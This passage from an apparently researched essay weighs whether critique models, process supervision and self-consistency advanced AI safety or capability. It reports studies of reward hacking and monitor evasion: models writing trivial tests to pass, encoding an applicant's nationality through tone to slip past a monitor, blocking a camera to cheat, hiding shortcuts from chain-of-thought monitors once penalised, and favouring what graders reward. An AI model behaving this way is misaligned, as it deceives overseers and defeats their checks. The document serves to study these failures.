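Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a different design could avoid much of the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee tried training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form while keeping the same answers. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. But they used much smaller models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A clear rewritten proof can help someone confirm an answer even if it doesn't show how the first model reached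 it.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When Kirchner and colleagues used one as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard for people to follow. DeepSeek's setup is closer to this case, because its proof-writer starts as a copy of the verifier. A strong critic may be better for raising scores and a weak one for keeping work readable, although Kirchner's group couldn't rule out that their settings suited some sizes better than others.

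### Critics in everyday use

The most detailed account of a critic in daily use is OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). It describes a reviewer that checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company. According to the paper, CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

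Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% on those written by people. OpenAI also offers the reviewer to customers, and by October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues say that it prevented several critical failures and that fewer changes now need later fixes.

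This is good evidence that engineers find the comments useful. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the company didn't compare similar teams with and without the reviewer, and engineers may change code in response to comments that are only slightly helpful. The group also warns that engineers may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Trębacz and colleagues found that reviewing for people and supplying a training reward call for different critics. A comment to a person is worth making only if

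P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. OpenAI therefore made its reviewer miss some bugs to avoid annoying people, since engineers ignore a noisy tool. In training, a false alarm wastes no engineer's time, so a critic can flag anything suspicious. It can also see more exact information about what the task requires.

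Evidence from outside code review is less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) combined AI and human ratings of conversations, choosing between them according to the AI's confidence. Adding human ratings improved on AI ratings alone by about 3%, but the best form of help for the humans, showing them search results and evidence, raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 90.7%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites studies in which teams of people and AI didn't reliably beat the stronger member alone. Teams of people and CriticGPT fit this pattern for thoroughness, though they did better on false alarms.

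### How the effect divides

Critique models have probably done more for capability than for safety so far. They have produced large gains in mathematics, with no person involved, when used to select answers and provide training rewards. They also clearly help people find ordinary flaws, but much of that benefit now comes from the critic's own skill, and it is less certain that people judge better with the critic's help than the critic does alone.

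The critic's skill still counts towards safety when it exceeds what a more capable general model would have. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the models they tested, but it suggests that specialized training improved detection far more than ordinary progress would have in the short run. The same skill could help an attacker find bugs to exploit, although they didn't think CriticGPT was good enough to make much difference.

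Safety teams' research on critiques looks better than the technique as a whole, because much of the capability gain would probably have happened without that research. Zhang and colleagues cite uses of best-of-N from 2005 and 2021, before Saunders's experiments. DeepSeek had its own reason to want a proof checker, and its paper cites neither Saunders's work nor CriticGPT, though citations are an incomplete record of influence. OpenAI does acknowledge CriticGPT's influence on its code reviewer, but that tool is mainly for oversight.

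How much that tool adds to safety depends on whether it can catch deliberate sabotage as well as accidental bugs, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two. The reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model, so an agent sabotaging code might be able to choose faults that the reviewer would miss. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in code written by Codex and in code written by people. The rates are similar, which is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a fault that the reviewer never mentions wouldn't affect either rate.

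## Process supervision: the gains in mathematics

DeepSeek's proof critic reads a finished proof and gives it one score. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, so it also shows where a solution went wrong. In 2023, OpenAI used it to get much better at picking out correct solutions to competition problems. Less than two years later, DeepSeek got higher scores by rewarding correct final answers and ignoring the steps.

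### Scoring a solution step by step

An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right, and it gives each new solution a single score. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine these estimates into one number.

The natural choice is the probability that every step is correct. If p₁ is the probability that the first step is correct, and each later p is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, then

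P(every step is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

One problem from OpenAI's labelling work describes a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator x. The answer is 14. The table compares invented scores for a correct solution and one that fails to double the 7.

| Step | Correct solution | Score | Faulty solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
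| 1 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.20 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.99 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.93 | | 0.17 |

Averaging the step scores gives the faulty solution a respectable 0.77, even though one bad step ruins it. Multiplying them avoids this problem but penalizes long solutions a little for their length. Four steps scored 0.97 each give 0.89, while eight give 0.78.

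An outcome label would mark the faulty solution wrong without locating the mistake. It can also reward bad reasoning. In one example from DeepMind, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

### DeepMind's comparison

That example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving (formerly of OpenAI), trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

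In the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contained at least one mistake.

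| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Right answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process-based training made little difference to the final answers, and the outcome-based version needed far less human input, at one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. Written solutions more clearly improved the reasoning, although the figures for reasoning mistakes are noisy. The 12.4% is an average over raters, and the true figure could be from 2.1% (counting only mistakes that both raters found) to 22.8% (counting mistakes that either found).

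The process reward model added very little. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to train it, but using it instead of the outcome reward model, on the same underlying model, cut wrong answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%. The outcome reward model seemed to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps lead less reliably to bad results.

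### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included Jan Leike and John Schulman, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. The group fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 on mathematical text and had it solve competition problems from the MATH dataset.

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The group mostly showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached wrong final answers, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

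For the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with about 72% for the outcome reward model, which was only slightly better than a majority vote. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores made little difference (77.6%).

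The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the process reward model's did not. On one trigonometry problem, GPT-4 found the right answer in only about 0.1% of its attempts, and the process reward model picked one of those correct solutions.

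Lightman and colleagues didn't train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning, so its mathematical ability stayed the same. The 78.2% is the score of a system that makes 1,860 attempts at each problem and submits one.

### A controlled comparison and new exams

The main test doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, and the process model's consisted mostly of convincing mistakes. The group therefore ran a second experiment with models that had used about 200 times less pretraining compute. The large process reward model took the place of the human labellers, and three sets of small reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels:

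- a judgement of each step, up to the first mistake;
- a single verdict from the large reward model on whether the whole solution was sound;
- an automatic check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, and verdicts on the whole solution did better than answer checks. Some of the weakness of ordinary outcome supervision therefore came from marking solutions correct when faulty reasoning had reached the right answer. But step labels still did better than whole-solution verdicts when both came from the same judge. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so learning only that a solution is wrong is not very informative.

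This also suggests why DeepMind found so little difference. In the small experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had labelled only 1,560 solutions.

The group also tested the large reward models on AP exams, which cover college-level material for American high-school students, and on the AMC, a mathematics competition. These exams came out after GPT-4's pretraining data had been collected. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

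| Exam | Questions | Outcome | Process | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Process supervision beat the outcome model by nine points overall, which is only about 21 questions, but it came first on every exam, including chemistry and physics. Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax because they expected supervising the reasoning to be safer as well.

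### The size of the gain

Davidson and colleagues estimate that process supervision had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 over outcome supervision. They put the improvement at 8 points in the small experiment. With outcome supervision, a model with 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher (72% versus 52%), so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same formula gives about 5 for the six-point gap between the large reward models.

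Training the process reward model took about 0.001% as much computation as pretraining GPT-4. The labels were the larger expense. At five seconds each, 800,000 labels would take about 1,100 hours, and judging a step of competition mathematics often takes more than five seconds.

The factor of 8 is the gain from replacing one kind of checker with another. Davidson and colleagues estimate that using an outcome-based checker, rather than none, gave a gain of more than a factor of 26 on grade-school problems. So most of the benefit of generating many solutions and choosing one did not require step labels, although the two estimates come from different benchmarks.

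### Step labels without people

Researchers soon found ways to replace the human labellers. One method, Math-Shepherd, takes the first t steps of a solution and has a model finish it several times. The label is

cₜ = number of completions with the right answer / number of completions.

If no completion succeeds, the method treats the solution as having already gone wrong.

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google reduced the computation this takes by using a binary search. They first test the midpoint of a faulty solution by sampling completions from that point. If some succeed, the mistake must be later, and if none do, it is probably earlier. With 16 steps and eight completions per test, finding the mistake takes about 32 completions instead of 128. The group produced 1.5 million labels this way.

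Their process reward model raised the score of Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 problems that OpenAI had set aside. Some of that gain came from combining the reward model with voting across many solutions. Since the labels depend only on final answers, nobody had to read or approve a step. By this stage, much of what researchers called process supervision was outcome feedback spread across the steps.

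### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without step labels. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and each received an advantage,

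A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

where r is the solution's own reward. If all 16 use the right format, the format reward cancels out. With four right solutions (reward 1) and twelve wrong ones (reward 0), the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Every step in a solution shares its advantage, so a useless detour gets credit if the answer is right. Over many solutions, though, good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

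R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in single attempts during training. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. DeepSeek-R1, which had further training, scored 97.3% on OpenAI's set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, also in single attempts.

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its "unsuccessful attempts" and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more resources and complicates training.

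DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which is what OpenAI had used them for. They failed as the reward in large-scale training, a use that Lightman's group had deliberately left for later. The company also cautioned that its failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

A model can learn from final-answer rewards only if it can already solve some problems by itself. When DeepSeek first tried this training on two smaller models, it saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their longer solutions tended to become repetitive. The method may therefore not have worked nearly as well with the models of 2022.

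### Whether step-level feedback is needed

Two months after DeepSeek-R1, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, gave a theoretical argument that outcome feedback can be nearly as informative. Suppose each step has a hidden reward, and the training data contains only the total for each solution. One can look for a rule that assigns rewards to steps so that they add up to the right totals, much as a shopper could work out the prices of individual items from enough receipts. With high probability, the error in judging a new model by this rule is at most a constant times

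H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N),

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions in the data, |R| is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C is a measure of coverage. It is large if the new model often takes steps that were rare in the data.

C compares how often the new model and the old data reach the same step, rather than the same complete solution. A new model that is twice as likely to take each of ten independent steps is 1,024 times as likely to produce that exact solution, so a bound based on whole solutions would be far worse. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms rather than from the data itself.

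The theorem offers limited reassurance for language models. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions to keep the same bound. A language model's situation is also usually described by everything it has written so far, so two different solutions rarely pass through the same situation, and much of the benefit of comparing steps instead of whole solutions disappears. The theorem shows that step labels aren't always necessary, but Lightman's experiment is still good evidence that they helped the reward models people were actually training.

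Another practical lesson from the paper is that automatic labels should credit a step for how much it changes the chance of success, rather than for how high that chance is afterwards. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 60% is good, while one that lowers it from 90% to 80% is a mistake, even though the second leaves the model more likely to succeed.

### Process reward models in 2026

Researchers still study process reward models, mostly as an addition to outcome checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, describes several such combinations. One, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates the reward model during training, so it needs no separate labelling stage. Another, for programming, rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, which limits what a model can gain from reasoning that merely looks good.

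*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a small number of step labels with plentiful outcome labels and drops the assumption that one mistake ruins a solution. Its reward model estimates the chance that each step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs an earlier error. This suits newer reasoning models, which often go back and correct mistakes. Multiplying the step scores would still penalise them for the original mistake.

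The supply of labels is still a problem. Deng, Liu and colleagues call reliable step labels a central bottleneck in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026). They take their labels from the internal workings of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks. The more strongly the model favours the subnetworks it chooses, the more confident it seems to be in the step. A process reward model trained on these labels beat the best automatic alternative by about 1.5 points on average, but the tests covered only five small open models from 2024. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that companies now sell.

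The main new use of process supervision is with agents. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so feedback along the way is valuable. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which applies process supervision to data analysis, describes a growing number of examples. One system checks a web-browsing agent's progress against a list of subgoals, and another uses a commercial model to judge the steps of a software-engineering agent.

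Agents' actions are also harder to label. Bhat (2026) points out in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a single action often isn't clearly correct or incorrect, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual result. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) adds that scoring each step with only a number is open to reward hacking and gives the agent no guidance on how to fix its reasoning.

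DeepSeek returned to models trained to judge reasoning in November 2025, ten months after R1, with the proof critic that Shao and colleagues trained. Judging the reasoning seems most useful where a program can't simply check the result, as with proofs.

### How much of the gain lasted

The 2023 gain on MATH didn't stay valuable for long. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 74.6% on the same 500 problems in single attempts, almost matching the GPT-4 system with its 1,860 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 later beat both easily. GPT-4o may have benefited from OpenAI's work on step labels, so its score doesn't clearly show progress without them.

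DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence, because DeepSeek tried process supervision, gave it up, and still matched OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, whatever part process supervision played in o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek's approach, training on solutions with correct final answers, was also older than OpenAI's study. It was the outcome-based method in DeepMind's 2022 comparison, where it was already nearly as accurate as process supervision.

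Process supervision therefore probably added little lasting capability to the leading models' mathematics, despite a compute-equivalent gain of 8 when it was new. It may have added more through search, proof-writing and agents, and companies may use it in ways they haven't published. But reasoning models would probably have arrived at about the same time even if safety-minded researchers had not worked on it.

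## Process supervision: whether it made reasoning safer

OpenAI presented its 2023 results in mathematics as good news for safety too. Three years later, AI companies read their models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and many researchers advise against rewarding or penalising that reasoning.

### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims that rewarding each correct step trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans". It also claims that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI hoped the better performance would encourage adoption, but added that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics.

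Only OpenAI's claim about the alignment tax rests on an experiment. Readers immediately objected that OpenAI had measured correct answers and no safety property. The link to safety was an analogy between a wrong step in algebra and a misaligned one. Lightman's group also never trained the solution-writing model on the step scores, so the experiment couldn't show how such training affects a model's reasoning. A negative alignment tax means that a safer method also performs better, so until someone shows that process supervision is safer, the better score counts only as a capability gain.

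DeepMind's 2022 comparison came closest to measuring safety. Training on written solutions reduced reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the correct answer, although final accuracy hardly changed. That is somewhat useful to people who rely on the reasoning, but mistakes are different from concealment, and a model has little to conceal when solving grade-school problems.

### Ought's argument

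The case for supervising process is older than OpenAI's results and doesn't depend on mathematics. Ought, a research organisation interested in using AI for scientific literature reviews, made it in *The spectrum* (2022). Developers who supervise outcomes adjust every part of a system until the final result scores well, while those who supervise process divide the task into steps that people understand and judge whether each step is the right thing to do.

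People already trust a lot of work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, rather than from watching similar telescopes succeed. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can look for relevant trials, discard the badly run ones and combine the rest, without waiting to see what happens to their health.

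Ought expected process supervision to have two benefits. The first was to make systems more capable at long-term planning. Policy decisions and forecasts decades ahead produce outcome data slowly or never, so systems trained on outcomes will tend to be better at persuading people in short conversations than at planning. Process supervision could correct that imbalance, and this gain in capability was part of the aim.

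The second benefit was safety. Nobody can write down an objective that rules out every unwanted side effect, so outcome training relies on measures of whether things seem good. A capable enough system will eventually learn to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to raise the score than doing the job. A system rewarded only for steps that people approve has less reason to look for a hidden route to the result, because it gets no reward for the result itself.

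Ought also predicted strong pressure in the opposite direction, because developers can nearly always improve a single metric by training the whole system on it. The parts then lose the separate roles that let people check them. Computer vision and language processing had both gone this way. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with rewards for final answers, is a later example.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, objects to the argument on the grounds that developers can plan which printed steps to approve but can only hope that those steps describe all the thinking that matters. For example, an AI might deliberate unseen for five hours and then propose one sensible email, and approving the email would give developers no assurance about the deliberation.

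The essay presents a version from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, as more defensible. In it, the AI can think in any way within a step, but training never rewards an action based on its real-world consequences. The AI therefore can't learn by trial and error that gaining money or influence is useful.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

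rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning up to 0.1 for valid tests and up to 1 for passing them. In an invented case, thorough tests earn 0.10 and the program passes 60% of them, for a total of 0.70. Trivial tests earn 0.09 and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.09. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA uses the same scores but trains that step only on the reward for the tests themselves, 0.10 against 0.09, so it favours the thorough ones.

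The first of the group's three environments used a small Gemini model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high training reward but scored low on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had learned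 to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and treated an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained with a long planning horizon blocked the camera and pushed in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the group's published data that a neural-network agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

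These results count against the simple form of OpenAI's claim, because the models that cheated had also received step-level scores. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if rewards still flow back through the whole sequence, a model learns steps that look good and also lead to a high score later. In that case, supervising the steps can make a bad process harder to notice.

The approval must also be independent of what happens next. When the group scored each loan summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the hidden use of nationality returned. The independence requirement rules out automatic step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from final answers. Much of the process supervision of 2024 therefore lacked the property that made MONA safer.

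### What MONA costs

MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition. That can be an improvement when the measure is faulty, as in the test-writing environment, but otherwise it is a real loss. For example, in 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a winning move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would have been very unlikely to approve it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert whose forecasts supply the approval, so it isn't limited to imitation. But they don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

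Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera environment with a trained classifier. The best version showed no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, so the low rate may reflect too little training more than a lasting drawback of the method. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* accepts that the alignment tax may be zero or negative today, but expects it to become very high as AI gets more powerful. An overseer who checks one step at a time can't easily judge an action that depends on everything learned earlier in a project.

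MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. A model can still flatter the user or write code that looks up the expected test outputs.

### Reading reasoning without rewarding it

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, the written steps were the solution. Newer reasoning models write out long reasoning before giving a separate answer, and this reasoning can reveal what a model is about to do. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model that read this reasoning could catch cheating on coding tasks far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitoring model could be weaker than the one it monitored.

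An obvious next step is to add the reader's verdict to the training reward, which is close to what OpenAI proposed in 2023. Early research found that a little of this training could help, but more of it taught models to hide their intentions. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this finding into a rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. The program checker in the earlier example lost its value as a warning for the same reason.

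*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

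*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common during training.

If those features track actual hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Those the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone relying on the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement even though hacking increased.

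Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning often produces anyway. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may differ between companies.

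Hidden reasoning can also arise without penalties. Farquhar's group once reversed the loan monitor's score by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. The group thinks the model was already reluctant to mention it. The reward for a correct loan decision was enough to make the hidden signal useful.

Developers also find the rule hard to follow. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that while it was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models. Written reasoning may also become less informative for reasons unrelated to rewards. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a news report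 that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for working outside the usual sequential reasoning.

### The risk in rewarding only results

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded doesn't make outcome training safe, because the model can still learn to care about whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that cares about what its developers want, since both behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

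The group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

where rate₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and rate₂ is how often the second does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about 0, and one that sides with the other authority has a negative gap.

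Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while preferences between the other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and this effect was much stronger in the late checkpoint than in the early one.

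The measure also gave a sensible result on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But Højmark's group didn't compare rewarding results with rewarding steps. A person or model that approves steps is also a grader, so process supervision could also produce a model that tries to please its grader. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* predicts this, with explanations to the overseer gradually turning into manipulation. MONA would limit what the model could gain, since the model would have no incentive to use one step to set up a deception that brings reward later.

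Readable reasoning also helps with this problem. Apollo Research found that, by the end of capability-focused training, some chains of thought contained elaborate speculation about tests and graders. Penalising those passages could remove the warning without removing the motive. Højmark and colleagues caution that what a model writes often doesn't match what it finally does, so they tested behaviour instead of relying on the text.

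### Actions, reasoning and finished solutions

Much of the disagreement comes from using "process supervision" for feedback on different things:

| What the overseer judges | Example | Possible safety benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, before their consequences are known | MONA | The model gains nothing from plans that the overseer doesn't understand | Useful but surprising actions earn no approval |
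| Written reasoning that precedes the answer | The accidental penalty at Google | The model may reason in ways people approve | The model hides its reasons and a monitor stops working |
| The steps of a finished solution | OpenAI's step scores and DeepSeek's proof critic | People or software can reject unsound work | If the score becomes a training reward, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes |

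The later warnings apply to the broader hope that developers could make reasoning safe by rewarding the thoughts they like, but not to OpenAI's 2023 experiment, in which the model had no chance to learn to fool the judge. A developer can still reward a clear, correct proof while leaving the reasoning that produced it unscored, so that a monitor can read it.

### How the effect divides

The demonstrated effects of process supervision are nearly all capability gains in mathematics. DeepMind also found that it reduced reasoning mistakes, which counts as a small safety gain.

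MONA is the best evidence that supervising process can prevent behaviour that a more capable model would otherwise learn. However, it probably reduces performance, and its safety benefit has appeared only in small, artificial environments. The negative alignment tax in mathematics came from a different method. Rewarding or penalising written reasoning so far seems more likely to reduce safety than to improve it, by making misbehaviour harder to detect.

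The balance between safety and capability could still change with AI agents, because a person or another model can judge each action before it takes effect. Developers already give agents feedback on intermediate steps because it improves performance. Whether this also makes agents safer depends largely on the source of the feedback. Scores that estimate how much each action contributes to the final result bring back the incentives of outcome training. An overseer's independent judgement could remove some of those incentives, but progress would be slower.

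## Self-consistency: a capability technique later used for checking

Self-consistency is a useful comparison because, unlike RLHF and critique models, it began as capability research and was later used to catch wrong answers.

### Voting on the answer

A language model can write its reasoning by taking the most likely next token at every step, which normally produces the same solution each time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models pick tokens partly at random instead, so that each attempt reasoned differently. They collected 40 attempts per question and kept the most common final answer:

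chosen answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th attempt, and 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning itself plays no part in the count.

In one of their problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The model's most likely solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of the random attempts reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Wang and colleagues expected that, in general, correct attempts would agree more often than mistaken ones, because mistakes can lead to many different answers.

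The table gives results for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time.

| Benchmark | Single most likely solution | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: grade-school mathematics | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA: algebra questions | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| SVAMP: short arithmetic problems | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge: school science | 85.2% | 88.7% |

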